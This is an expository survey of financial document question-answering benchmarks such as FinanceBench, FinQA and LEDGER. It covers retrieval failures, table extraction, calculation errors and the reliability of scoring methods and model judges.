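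LitTraceQA uses a figure as the main evidence for 22.7 percent of the questions in its larger collection. This share may overstate how thoroughly it tests figures, because its automatic check looks for the evidence in the extracted text and so tends to remove questions that can be answered only by looking at the picture. The robot question, for example, counts as a figure question, but all four of its numbers appear in sentences.

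## Finding facts in financial filings

A company filing is more likely than a novel to state an answer outright, next to a label, but the same label also appears beside other figures. The filings behind FinanceBench average 143 pages (Sarin, Singh and Mehta, 2026, *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs*). The filings give most line items for two or three years, and the next year's filing repeats the figures for some of those years.

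### One question and three wrong passages

Suppose an analyst asks for the net receivables of Calder Pumps, the invented manufacturer, at the end of 2024. Net receivables are what customers owe a company, minus the amount it doesn't expect to collect. The right passage is the balance sheet in Calder's 10-K for 2024, where the line "Accounts receivable, net" shows $71 million for 2024 and $64 million for 2023. Three other passages have a line with the same label.

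| Passage | "Accounts receivable, net" | Wrong answer it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Calder's 10-K for 2023, balance sheet | 66 (2023), 58 (2022) | $66 million, from the wrong year |
| Calder's 10-K for 2024, cash flow statement | (7) | $7 million, the increase during the year |
| Orrin's 10-K for 2024, balance sheet | 81,200 (2024), 78,900 (2023) | $81.2 million, from the wrong company |

A search system can't choose the right line from its label alone. The company's name, the year and the title of the statement would help identify it, but they often appear in a heading or on the cover page, and chunking may separate them from the line. *SECQUE* tested adding a short header with the company, filing type and date to each page of evidence, and the configuration that worked best across its models included this header.

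Calder's two reports also give different figures for 2023, $66 million in the older one and $64 million in the newer. This happens when a company restates a figure, for example after it decides to sell a division and moves that division's receivables to another line. A benchmark with a single gold answer will mark one of the two figures wrong unless the question names the filing. Fiscal year labels can also differ. FinanceBench labels a year that ends in January 2023 as FY2023, but some retailers call the same year fiscal 2022.

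There is some evidence that fiscal periods cause the most trouble. In *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), Ma, Tai and colleagues gave a multi-agent system four extra instructions based on its earlier mistakes, then removed them one at a time. Removing the instruction on matching fiscal periods lowered the score most, from 4.55 to 4.21 out of 5 on their own 114 questions.

Filings also contain repeated text, especially in the sections on risk. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the main risks facing Zeekr, a Chinese maker of electric cars. A baseline system ranked standard paragraphs on Chinese listing rules and Cayman Islands holding companies above the passages on Zeekr's expansion into Europe and its dependence on sales in China. Ranking by similarity favors the standard paragraphs because they are about risk, but they would fit many other companies equally well.

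### What FinanceBench contains

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) has a full set of 10,231 questions on 40 US public companies, using filings from 2015 to 2023. Fifteen annotators with a background in finance produced the final data. The paper gives the number of filings as 361 in its main text and 360 in its appendix, while Sarin and colleagues give 368. Annual 10-Ks supply 93 percent of the questions. A typical question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in FY2022, and the gold answer is $63,078 million. Every question comes with its evidence text and a page number.

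| Question type | How the team made the questions | Full set | Public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-relevant | 25 standard questions put to 37 companies, such as whether the company paid a dividend in the last year | 925 | 50 |
| Novel | An annotator wrote each question for one company and one filing | 1,323 | 50 |
| Metrics-generated | A program filled templates with 18 standard figures and ratios derived from them | 7,983 | 50 |

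Metrics-generated questions make up 78 percent of the full set and a third of the public one. Models did worst on this type in most of the original tests, so a system would probably score higher on the public questions than on the full set.

Islam and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on the public questions in November 2023. They tested 16 configurations, varying the model, the way the filings were supplied and the order of the prompt, and read all 2,400 answers. The table shows results for the eight main configurations, in percent.

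| What the model received | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | GPT-4-Turbo | 9 | 3 | 88 |
| Passages from one index of all the filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| Passages from one index of all the filings | Llama 2 | 19 | 70 | 11 |
| Passages from an index of the right filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| Passages from an index of the right filing | Llama 2 | 41 | 54 | 5 |
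| The right filing in full | GPT-4-Turbo | 79 | 17 | 4 |
| The right filing in full | Claude 2 | 76 | 21 | 3 |
| The pages with the evidence | GPT-4-Turbo | 85 | 15 | 0 |

The most quoted result from FinanceBench is that GPT-4-Turbo failed to answer 81 percent of the questions correctly when it used a shared index. Search caused most of those failures, since the same model got 85 percent right when it was given the evidence pages. With the shared index, Llama 2 was correct equally often but gave wrong answers to 70 percent of the questions. When GPT-4-Turbo failed, it mostly declined to answer, which an analyst would much prefer to a wrong answer.

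Some filings run to 250 pages, so for the full-text test the team cut the longest ones to their first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of FinanceBench's questions concern the earlier parts of the documents, so the cut did little harm, but the benchmark hardly tests the later parts. The order of the prompt mattered far more. When the question came before the filing instead of after it, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 79 to 25 percent and Claude 2's from 76 to 37 percent.

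### Simple lookups and complex calculations

Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*, sorted the public questions by difficulty, leaving out nine because the source documents were missing or the links no longer worked. Of the remaining 141, 53 need a single figure, 47 need a complex calculation from several figures, and 18 need a comparison of a few figures. Eight ask for a change over time, and nine ask for a calculation and a verdict on whether the result is healthy. The other six ask for an explanation or are unusually tricky.

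They then tested GPT-3.5 with ten retrieved chunks. It correctly answered 63 percent of the easier questions (lookups, comparisons and simple changes) and 18 percent of the harder ones. Next they ran the model in a loop, where it broke the question into parts, searched for each part and checked whether it had found enough information. Accuracy rose to 91 percent on the easier questions, 69 percent on the harder ones and 82 percent overall, up from 43 percent overall.

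One of the questions concerned Verizon's quick ratio, which is cash plus net receivables, divided by current liabilities. The one-pass system replied that its passages didn't contain the necessary figures. The looping system found all three and calculated

($2,605 million + $24,506 million) ÷ $50,171 million = 0.54.

Each of the three figures needed to calculate a quick ratio is easy to look up, but a single search for "quick ratio" may return none of them. Much of the apparent difficulty with arithmetic is therefore difficulty with search.

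### Scores from 2023 to 2026

By 2026 the best published scores were above 90 percent. The table compares results from 2026 with GPT-4-Turbo's from 2023 on the same task. The 2026 results come from Suresh and colleagues (first and last rows, May), Sarin and colleagues (second row, November) and Chi and colleagues (third row, July).

| What the system had to do | November 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
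| Find the filing, then the answer | 19% | 92% (GPT-5-mini as an agent) |
| Search within the right filing | 50% | 82% (GPT-5.4 with a knowledge graph) |
| Read the right filing in full | 79% | 45% (model not named) |
| Answer from the right pages | 85% | 94% (GPT-5-mini) |

The largest gain is in the first row, the only one in which the system had to find the filing. In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo scored 66 points lower with the shared index than when given the right pages. Microsoft's agent, running on GPT-5-mini, scored 2 points lower than GPT-5-mini did when given the right pages. The agent scored 91.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

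The 2026 search was somewhat easier than the original because it covered only the 84 filings that the public questions draw on, compared with 360 in 2023. FinanceBench questions also tend to name the company and year, and the agent's search tool returns titles and file names, so the agent can pick a filing by matching its title. It used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, about the length of one whole filing, so it saves few tokens compared with reading the right filing in full, but it doesn't need to be told which filing that is.

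Suresh and colleagues also list 24.24 percent for "traditional RAG" and 32.71 percent for an agent with keyword tools. A single run on 150 questions could not produce either percentage, and the second comes from another team's paper. The comparison probably mixes different models and question sets, so it is less certain that the agent beats ordinary retrieval than that it scores close to the result with the right pages.

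Sarin and colleagues at the investment company BlackRock had GPT-5.4 convert each filing into a graph of companies, figures, periods and the relations between them. For each question, the system searched only the graph of the correct filing. It answered 123 of 150 questions correctly. An agent that had to search 84 filings did better because it could open the original text, while the graph held only what GPT-5.4 had extracted.

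Different marking probably explains much of the apparent steep drop to 45 percent for full-text reading. Islam and colleagues accepted small rounding errors and valid answers that differed from the gold answer. Chi and colleagues had a model grade answers on a five-point scale, and the 45 percent includes only those it judged fully correct.

### FinSAgent and the full 10-K

FinSAgent is a retrieval system for filings. Chi and colleagues, most of them at SimpleWay.AI or Canadian universities, built it and ran all the comparisons with other systems. It divides a question among up to five agents (general, quantitative, market, legal and company), each responsible for particular sections of the 10-K. Before an agent searches, it reads short summaries of the most relevant parts of the collection so that its queries use the filings' own terms. Each query runs as a keyword search, an embedding search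 and a search over section summaries. A small trained model then lowers the rank of passages that match the topic but probably aren't evidence, using signals such as overlapping numbers and years.

For comparison, Chi and colleagues gave a long-context model the full 10-K without retrieval. The judge marked 64 of the model's 143 answers fully correct. The model averaged 2.98 out of 5, against 3.32 for FinSAgent with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 3.59 with Qwen3-Max. Chi and colleagues conclude that planned retrieval works better than reading the whole document. They had chosen FinanceBench as the fairest test for full-text reading, since the answer usually lies in one annual report.

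The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The paper does not name the full-text model, so its score may reflect a weaker model as much as the method. A baseline with web search scored 3.35, against 3.32 for FinSAgent with the same model, and the lead that the paper emphasizes appears only when FinSAgent switches to Qwen3-Max. Human ratings are more favorable to FinSAgent. Annotators with a background in finance graded 50 answers from each of three systems as wrong, partly correct or fully correct, without knowing which system had written them. They judged 66 percent of FinSAgent's answers fully correct, against 52 and 40 percent for the other two systems.

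The paper's figures on recall, the share of annotated evidence passages that the system retrieved, are more useful than the rankings. With about 35 chunks per question, FinSAgent reached 76 percent on FinanceBench and 83 percent on SECQUE. On two in-house sets about the car brands Lotus and Zeekr, it reached 50 and 40 percent. Those questions concern several entities at once and may have more passages to find, which would lower recall even if the search worked equally well. Still, a company that chose FinSAgent for its FinanceBench result could find that it misses more than half of the evidence in the company's own documents.

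### Why 150 public questions are weak evidence now

Islam and colleagues published the 150 questions in November 2023, and any model trained after that date may have seen them. Anyone can download them with their answers and source filings from GitHub or Hugging Face, while the full set requires a license. GPT-4-Turbo scored 9 percent without documents, which shows that memory helped little in 2023, but a model from 2026 would need its own closed-book test.

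Developers have also used the questions to improve their systems. Nguyen and colleagues trained an embedding model and GPT-3.5 on 100 of them and tested on the other 41, where accuracy rose from 37 to 59 percent. But the public set contains each of the 25 standard questions twice, for different companies or filings, so a random split puts many of them in both the training and test sets. Training on thousands of questions that GPT-3.5 had written from the same filings brought little or no gain, so the improvement probably came in part from learning how FinanceBench words its questions and answers. *Bad Genius* (2026) holds out 15 of the 50 domain-relevant questions and 15 of the 50 novel ones for a final check on an agent developed with the others, which avoids the problem but makes the test even smaller.

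Scores are also close to the highest the set can measure. GPT-5-mini still missed nine questions when it had the right pages, and Islam and colleagues concede that some gold answers are disputable, such as whether a company counts as "capital-intensive". Two strong systems may differ by three or four questions, so the disputed ones could decide which leads.

The public questions never require more than one filing. In *BigFinanceBench* (2026), 280 of 928 questions need several sources. People with experience at banks and hedge funds wrote the 537 questions in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025). They were told to write questions that need several documents, all from 2024 or later.

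*Show Your Work* (2026) uses the newest filings, the latest 10-K and 10-Q from each of 45 large US companies as of mid-November 2026. Of its 1,000 questions, 125 have no answer in the pages supplied. A system must quote its evidence word for word, and a program checks the answer against the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings. Using recent filings limits contamination, and the program removes the need for a model judge. But each question comes with only three pages (the right one, its neighbor and a random one), so the benchmark tests whether a system can read those pages and decline to answer when they lack the answer. It provides little evidence of how well a system can search a 143-page document.

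### SECQUE and KG-MuLQA

Three financial analysts wrote SECQUE's 565 questions from 45 filings by 29 companies. Of the questions, 220 are about comparisons and trends, 188 are about ratios, 85 are about risk factors and 72 ask for an analyst's insight. Some compare different companies, which FinanceBench questions don't do. One ratio question asks how Nvidia's interest coverage (operating income divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. It rose from 16.1 to 128.3 because operating income grew from $4.2 billion to $33.0 billion while interest expense stayed almost the same.

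SECQUE gives the model the relevant pages, five chunks on average, so it tests analysis but not search. GPT-4o, the best of seven models, answered 69 percent of the questions fully correctly. All the models did well on questions about risk factors, which need only careful reading, and worse on ratios and comparisons. With a prompt written for finance, the models' answers were about half as long, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 64 to 38 percent. Chi and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into a search test by withholding the pages. Basic RAG with DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.67 out of 5 on that test.

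Tatarinov, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *KG-MuLQA*, used credit agreements, the contracts between a company and its lenders, which companies also file with the SEC. They took 170 agreements from 2013 to 2022, averaging about 84,000 tokens. Annotators marked the people, organizations, roles and addresses in each, and a program turned these marks into a graph and produced 20,139 questions from templates. Because a program builds every question, it can also calculate how difficult the question is:

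L = H + P + S,

where H is the number of links to follow, P is 1 if the answer has several parts and 0 otherwise, and S is the number of set operations, such as "and" or "not". Asking for a person's position gives L = 1. Asking who is treasurer but not vice president of the company at a certain address gives L = 5. The model must go from the address to the company, from the company to its positions and from there to the people (H = 3), then keep those who hold one title and lack the other (S = 2).

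Tatarinov and colleagues gave 16 models from 2024 and 2025 the full text of the documents, with up to 50 questions in each prompt. Every question had an answer, but the share of "Not found" replies rose from 15 percent at the lowest difficulty level to 77 percent at the highest. People's performance stayed stable across levels, so the harder questions were not simply unclear. Asking 50 questions at once may have lowered all the scores, but it doesn't explain why they fell so steeply with difficulty. Some of the links the models missed appear only in the layout of an agreement, such as a signature block that places a person's name under a company's. Readers can tell from the layout that the person signs for the company, but the models often missed the connection unless a sentence stated it.

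## Calculating from financial tables

Many financial questions ask for a number that the filing doesn't print, so a system that has found the right page must still pick figures from a table and calculate with them. A simple example is UDA's question about cash dividends, whose gold answer is a 16 percent increase from 2015 to 2016. The annual report might contain a table like the one below, in which only 0.29 and 0.25 come from the benchmark and the other figures are fictional.

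| | 2016 | 2015 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividends per share (dollars) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Total cash dividends (thousands of dollars) | 29,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |

The system has to choose a row, take the figures for the two years and calculate the increase:

(0.29 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 0.16, or 16 percent.

Any of these steps can go wrong, and so can the earlier conversion of the PDF into text.

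| Error | What the system does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | Starts from 2014: (0.29 − 0.20) ÷ 0.20 | 45% |
| Wrong base | Divides by the newer figure: (0.29 − 0.25) ÷ 0.29 | 13.8% |
| Shifted column | Joins 0.29 to the row label, so 0.25 lands under 2016 and 0.20 under 2015: (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ 0.20 | 25% |
| Wrong scale | Reads thousands as millions when the question is how much total dividends rose | $4 billion instead of $4 million |

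The wrong percentages are all plausible for a dividend, so they are harder to spot than the scale error. The scale error also has no effect on a percentage change when both figures come from the same row, since (29,000 − 25,000) ÷ 25,000 is 16 percent in any unit, but it does matter when the figures come from places that use different units.

### Short extracts and full filings

For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) paid eleven finance professionals about $2 a question to write 8,281 questions on pages from the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. The average extract has only 688 tokens. The professionals recorded each calculation as a short program of up to five steps. To find the percentage increase in a dividend that rose from 0.25 to 0.29, the program would subtract 0.25 from 0.29 and divide the result by 0.25. About 59 percent of the programs have a single step, and 45 percent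 of all operations are divisions, so choosing the right number to divide by often matters.

One question asks how the number of Garmin shares that vested changed from 2005 to 2006, which the page doesn't state. The text gives the total value of the vested shares as $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, evidently in thousands. The table gives an average value per option of $20.01 and $9.48. The answer is

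9,413 ÷ 20.01 − 8,249 ÷ 9.48 ≈ −400,

a fall of about 400,000 shares. Two outside professionals matched the gold answers on 91 percent of a sample of 200 questions, crowd workers on 51 percent. The best system of 2021 scored 65 percent on FinQA's test. Some of the professionals' misses are probably faults in the gold answers, so small differences between systems that score above 90 percent mean little.

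*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions on 2,757 extracts, each with a table and at least two paragraphs about it. About 42 percent of the questions need arithmetic. The gold answer includes the scale (such as thousand, million or percent) where one applies, so a system must get both the number and the scale right. One question asks what share of Microsoft's 2019 revenue came from its commercial cloud business. The text gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion, and the table gives total revenue as 125,843, in millions. The correct answer is 30.28 percent, but a system that divides 38.1 by 125,843 without converting the units gets 0.03 percent.

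The question writers had the page in front of them, so many of their questions make sense only with that page. "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" could refer to almost any company. Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering*, point out that the correct answer to such a question depends on the document, which makes it unsuitable for testing search. They describe a newer suite, T²-RAGBench, which contains 23,088 examples from FinQA and related sets, reworded so that each makes sense on its own.

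*DocFinQA* (2024) keeps 7,437 questions from FinQA but replaces the short excerpt given with each one with the full filing, which raises the average length from under 700 words to 123,000. The system is given the right filing but has to find the table in it, and the filing often exceeds 150 pages. Miola and colleagues report that both retrieval systems and models that read the full text do markedly worse on the longest documents.

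UDA restores the filings in a similar way, and Hui and colleagues measured how much scores drop when the evidence has to be retrieved. GPT-4-Turbo scored 45.9 on the FinQA questions with five retrieved chunks and 69.4 with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 51.0 with the marked passages, higher than GPT-4-Turbo with retrieved ones. On Wikipedia pages, using the marked passages instead of retrieved ones made almost no difference. A model can often answer a general question from a related passage or from memory, but a calculation needs the figures in particular table cells.

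*Halo* (2026) describes a search for diluted earnings per share, which counts shares the company may still have to issue. The retriever ranked a passage on basic earnings per share above the one on diluted earnings, and the model answered from it. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* describes a retriever trained on 26,879 near misses of this kind, such as the right line item for the wrong year or for one division instead of the whole company. The share of evidence that reached the top five passages rose from 72.6 to 82.3 percent.

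### Getting the table out of the PDF

Hui and colleagues tested parsing separately from search by giving the model the page with the right table. They tried five ways of turning the table into text on 341 table questions from FinQA. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| How the table reached the model | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked table | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o converts an image of the table | 72.4 | 56.3 |
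| Raw text from the PDF | 68.0 | 51.6 |
| Computer-vision pipeline | 61.3 | 44.6 |
| The same pipeline, with a language model rewriting its output | 52.4 | 40.2 |

GPT-4-Turbo's score differed by less than two questions between hand-checked tables and GPT-4o's tables. Even with a clean table from the right page, the model missed more than a quarter of the questions.

Raw text usually keeps the line breaks, which are enough to read a simple table. A vision pipeline rebuilds the grid, and it can put a figure in the wrong cell or drop it when the table has an unusual layout. The language model that rewrote the pipeline's output made it worse, probably because it had only the faulty version to work from.

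Chen and colleagues selected simple tables. They kept only pages with at most one table and excluded tables with more than 20 rows, more than two header rows or complex nesting. Raw text would probably do worse on the tables they left out, which include many that an analyst needs.

Llama-3-8B scored 7.9 points higher with hand-checked tables than with raw text, a 15 percent improvement, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 3.9 points higher, a 6 percent improvement. Careful parsing therefore helps a company more if it runs a small model on its own computers. On 100 questions about tables in research papers, the hand-checked tables made almost no difference to either model.

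More recent software reads digits very well but still often misaligns columns, as happened in the dividend example. For *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) had fifteen people grade about 1,150 tables that the text-recognition model DeepSeek-OCR-2 had extracted from annual reports. The numbers were almost always right, but the graders found only 81.5 percent of the tables correctly aligned.

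### Reasoning in steps and generated code

Once a model has the figures, it can answer directly, reason step by step in writing, or write a program to calculate the answer. Hui and colleagues compared these three methods on FinQA questions with five retrieved chunks.

| Model | Direct answer | Steps | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.9 | 45.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |
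| CodeLlama-13B | 10.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 |

One question is what percentage of share-based compensation expense related to stock options. When prompted for a direct answer, Llama-3-8B gave 100 percent. When prompted for steps, it divided $7 million by $36 million and correctly answered 19.4 percent. When prompted for code, it wrote none and answered 94.4 percent. GPT-4-Turbo tended to write out steps even when prompted for a direct answer, which explains why it scored the same with the direct and step-by-step prompts.

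The poor result for code is surprising, since a computer doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. Hui and colleagues attribute it to long inputs and badly parsed tables. The model still has to copy the right figures into the program, and if it copies the wrong ones, the answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The prompt Hui and colleagues used was also basic.

*Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* reports a much better result for code with DeepSeek-V3, a newer model. The system checks each program before and after running it, and the model can repair a faulty program up to twice. Arithmetic mistakes had caused 38.8 percent of the basic system's errors, and the number of these mistakes fell by 88 percent. Some of that drop may come from other parts of the system, such as the retriever. The most common remaining error was extracting the wrong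 data from the text.

Whether current models still need such help depends on the model. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial calculations, supplying the figures and requiring only the final number, with no written steps. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, solved 49 of 50 and got one average wrong (24.71 instead of 24.05). Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, solved 72 of 100, and all its errors on changes between two periods came from dropping the minus sign. The older Mistral-7B solved 29 of 100 and turned a fall of 9.44 percent into a rise of 6.83 percent. Python solved all 100. Fifty problems are only enough to place GPT-5's error rate somewhere below about 10 percent. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better.

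Long sums are harder. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a question that requires averaging 14 values from a table. Two older systems found the right cells but answered 3,439.61 and 3,399.74 instead of 3,685.45. One of them listed the values to add but got the sum wrong.

Published examples of arithmetic errors need checking too. *FinChain* (2025) lists a multiplication by GPT-5-mini as a typical calculation error, but the model's answer is correct to the cent. The model multiplied 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 and got 6,693,751.51. The expert audit gives the correct result as about 6.68 million, which comes from rounding 1.8632 to 1.86 before multiplying.

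Arithmetic mistakes cause few of the errors on longer documents. *FinMMDocR* (2025) tests models that read financial documents as images, and 5 of the 100 errors it analyzed were arithmetic. The most common cause was misreading the document. Code also can't correct a wrong formula, such as a percentage with the wrong base, and *FinanceReasoning* (2025) found that formula errors became more common as questions got harder.

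Code also cannot correct figures from the wrong company. Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how Nvidia's revenue had changed in the last quarter. The system answered that revenue had risen 7.6 percent to $7.10 billion. Python had done the calculation and a checking program had confirmed that every number matched, but the figures were sample data for AMD, another chip company.

### Labels from machine-readable filings

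FinQA and TAT-QA depend on people to read each page and write down the right number, and people make some of the same mistakes as models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a study of questions on annual reports, found that annotators easily mistake one division's figure for the whole company's. They also search for a keyword and miss a footnote or header on the previous page. Reviewers revised 67 gold answers that were incomplete and 15 that contained claims the source didn't support.

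LEDGER, by Moslonka and colleagues, covers 4,999 annual reports by 738 companies for the years 2009 to 2024. It checks up to 31 figures for each company and year, including revenue, net income, total assets and operating cash flow. A program takes most of the gold values from machine-readable tags in SEC filings, which are in a format called XBRL and record what each figure measures, its period and its unit. It takes the rest from commercial sources such as Yahoo Finance, mainly for companies that are not listed in the US.

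Tags have several advantages over annotators' labels. They distinguish basic from diluted earnings per share and specify the unit, so nobody has to interpret a table heading. They are also cheaper, since paying annotators FinQA's rate of $2 each for LEDGER's 118,048 labels would cost about $236,000. Benchmark builders can add new filings each year, which helps limit contamination, and can calculate growth rates and margins from the tagged figures with a formula.

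In one LEDGER test, a model receives a full report of about 100,000 tokens and must find one figure. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, got 91.4 percent of the figures right. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B got 15.0 percent right because it consistently reported figures at the wrong scale. When it had to fill in a fixed form with all 31 figures, the scale error mostly disappeared and it got 65.5 percent right. A model that finds most of the right lines can therefore still score very low by repeating one mistake.

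LEDGER's questions cover only reported figures, so they test whether a model picks the right cell and scale but not whether it can calculate. A label taken from the tags can differ from the number printed in the report if the company later restated the figure, as Calder did with its 2023 receivables. The commercial data can also contain errors. Because the tags don't give page numbers, a program searched each report for the value and a language model graded the matches to label the relevant pages. An expert agreed with about 92 percent of 60 sampled grades.

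Miola and colleagues built FinRAG-QA from bank statements. Practitioners collected the values from 209 reports by 24 European and US banks for 2019 to 2023, including 89 Pillar 3 reports, in which banks disclose their capital and risks under international banking rules. The reports average 198,000 words. Each of the 999 questions names the bank, the year and one of ten indicators, so it has the same answer whichever report a system finds. A typical question asks for the total assets of Banco BPM in 2023, in millions, and the answer is 202,131.973.

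These labels depend on the practitioners' care, but they cover disclosures that the SEC's data does not. They also record whether each value appears in a table and which year's report it came from, because a 2022 figure may come from the 2023 report. None of the answers needs a calculation beyond converting the unit. In tests from late 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o still gave the correct figure only 44.6 percent of the time when the retrieved text contained it, and o1 did so 79.0 percent of the time. Strict marking may explain some of the errors, since an answer rounded to the nearest million usually counts as wrong.

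## Scoring answers and allowing for error

The gold answer to the question about Banco BPM's total assets is 202,131.973 million. Whether "about 202 billion" counts as correct depends on the marking rule, and benchmarks use four main ones. Exact match accepts only the gold answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Numerical match accepts any number within a set margin of the gold one. With a model judge, a language model grades the system's answer using the question and the gold answer.

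The table applies the four rules to possible answers to the question about Calder's 2024 revenue, for which the gold answer is "$460 million".

| System's answer | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Number within 1% | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $460 million | Right | 1.00 | Right | Right |
| Calder's revenue was $460 million in 2024 | Wrong | 0.44 | Right, if the program picks out 460 and not 2024 | Right |
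| $640 million | Wrong | 0.50 | Wrong | Wrong |
| $462 million | Wrong | 0.50 | Right | Depends on its instructions |

### Word overlap and model judges

To calculate F1, a program treats both answers as bags of words. Precision is the share of the system's words that also appear in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the system used. Li and colleagues give an example in which the gold answer is "Allyson Kalia" and the system replies, "Allyson Kalia is convicted of the murder of Kiran's younger brother, Rosetta." Two of the twelve words match, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1:

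F1 = 2 × (1/6 × 1) ÷ (1/6 + 1) = 0.29.

The wrong answer "Allyson Brown" would score 0.50.

Li and colleagues had a model judge rescore answers to ∞Bench's open English questions, which the benchmark scores by F1.

| System | F1 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, truncated text | 31.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, truncated text | 20.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, text in parts, with a vote | 31.2 | 85.5 |

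No fixed formula converts between F1 and judge scores, because F1 also depends on how wordy each system's answers are. For example, the small model with the vote is 0.3 points behind GPT-4o on F1 but 2.6 points ahead on the judge's score.

In a more extreme case from UDA, Hui and colleagues scored eight models on questions from Natural Questions by both F1 and the judge. Qwen-1.5-32B came first by F1 (41.3) and last by the judge (65.6), while Mistral-7B came last by F1 (27.3) and second by the judge (83.0). The judge gave each answer 0 to 4 points, which Hui and colleagues rescaled to 100, so 83.0 doesn't mean 83 percent of the answers were correct. UDA's overall average also mixes F1 on some parts with exact match on others. Scores are comparable only if they use the same measure on the same questions.

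### How close a number must be

UDA accepts answers to its FinQA questions that are within 1 percent of the gold answer, to allow for rounding. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial answers, allows 2 percent. Because these margins are relative, they are strict on small percentages. If the gold answer is 19.44 percent, "19 percent" is off by 2.3 percent of the gold answer and fails under both rules.

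Units matter more than rounding. FinQA stores many percentages as decimal fractions, such as 0.16, while models usually write "16%". The marking program in *Confidently Wrong* tries five scale conventions, and 58 to 61 percent of the FinQA answers it accepted needed a change of scale. Treating 0.16 and 16 percent as equal is harmless, but a rule that also treated $4 million and $4 billion as equal would hide a serious error. According to *FinanceReasoning*, the scoring for an earlier dataset, FinanceMath, ignores signs, so a system could report a fall as a rise and still be marked correct.

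### Checking a judge against people

To find out whether a judge is reliable, researchers mark a sample of answers by hand and compare the verdicts. The plain rate of agreement can mislead. If 90 percent of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

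*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compares how an automated judge and people assess answers written by GPT-4o. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge and people both accept 61.2 percent of the answers and both reject 27.1 percent, so they agree on 88.3 percent. The judge accepts 62.1 percent overall and people accept 72.0 percent, so by chance they would agree on 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 55.3 percent. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553) = 0.74. Nearly all the disagreements are over answers that people accept and the judge rejects, because the judge rejects some answers that are right but less specific than the gold answer. It therefore puts GPT-4o's accuracy about ten points lower than people do.

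The judges for the long-document suites did better. For LaRA, Li and colleagues checked 100 answers per question type from each of two models and found kappas between 0.90 and 0.98. For SagaScale, Du and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 on 100 answers, or about four disagreements if half of those answers were right. The SagaScale check used only questions whose gold answers had been confirmed, so its kappa does not reflect the effect of errors in the answer key.

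GPT-4o was the judge in both suites, but its good results there don't carry over to other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick which of two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one set and twentieth on another. Anyone using a judge on a new kind of question should check it again on those questions.

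### Long answers, numbers and favoritism

Judges are most reliable on short, definite answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a judge agreed with a marking program on 99.3 percent of whole-number exam answers. Financial answers vary more in units and rounding. In *Confidently Wrong*, a judge and a marking program followed the same conventions, and the judge agreed with the program on 54 of 60 answers the program had accepted and 56 of 60 it had rejected.

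An LLM judge often scores a long answer against a checklist of points. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) wrongly credited 10.4 percent of the points missing from answers but overlooked only 0.1 percent of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines caused 25 of the 85 errors, so rewording a few lines might have removed many of the errors. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long financial answers, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of finance annotators on whether the numbers were right, but at only 0.63 on whether the reports supported the claims.

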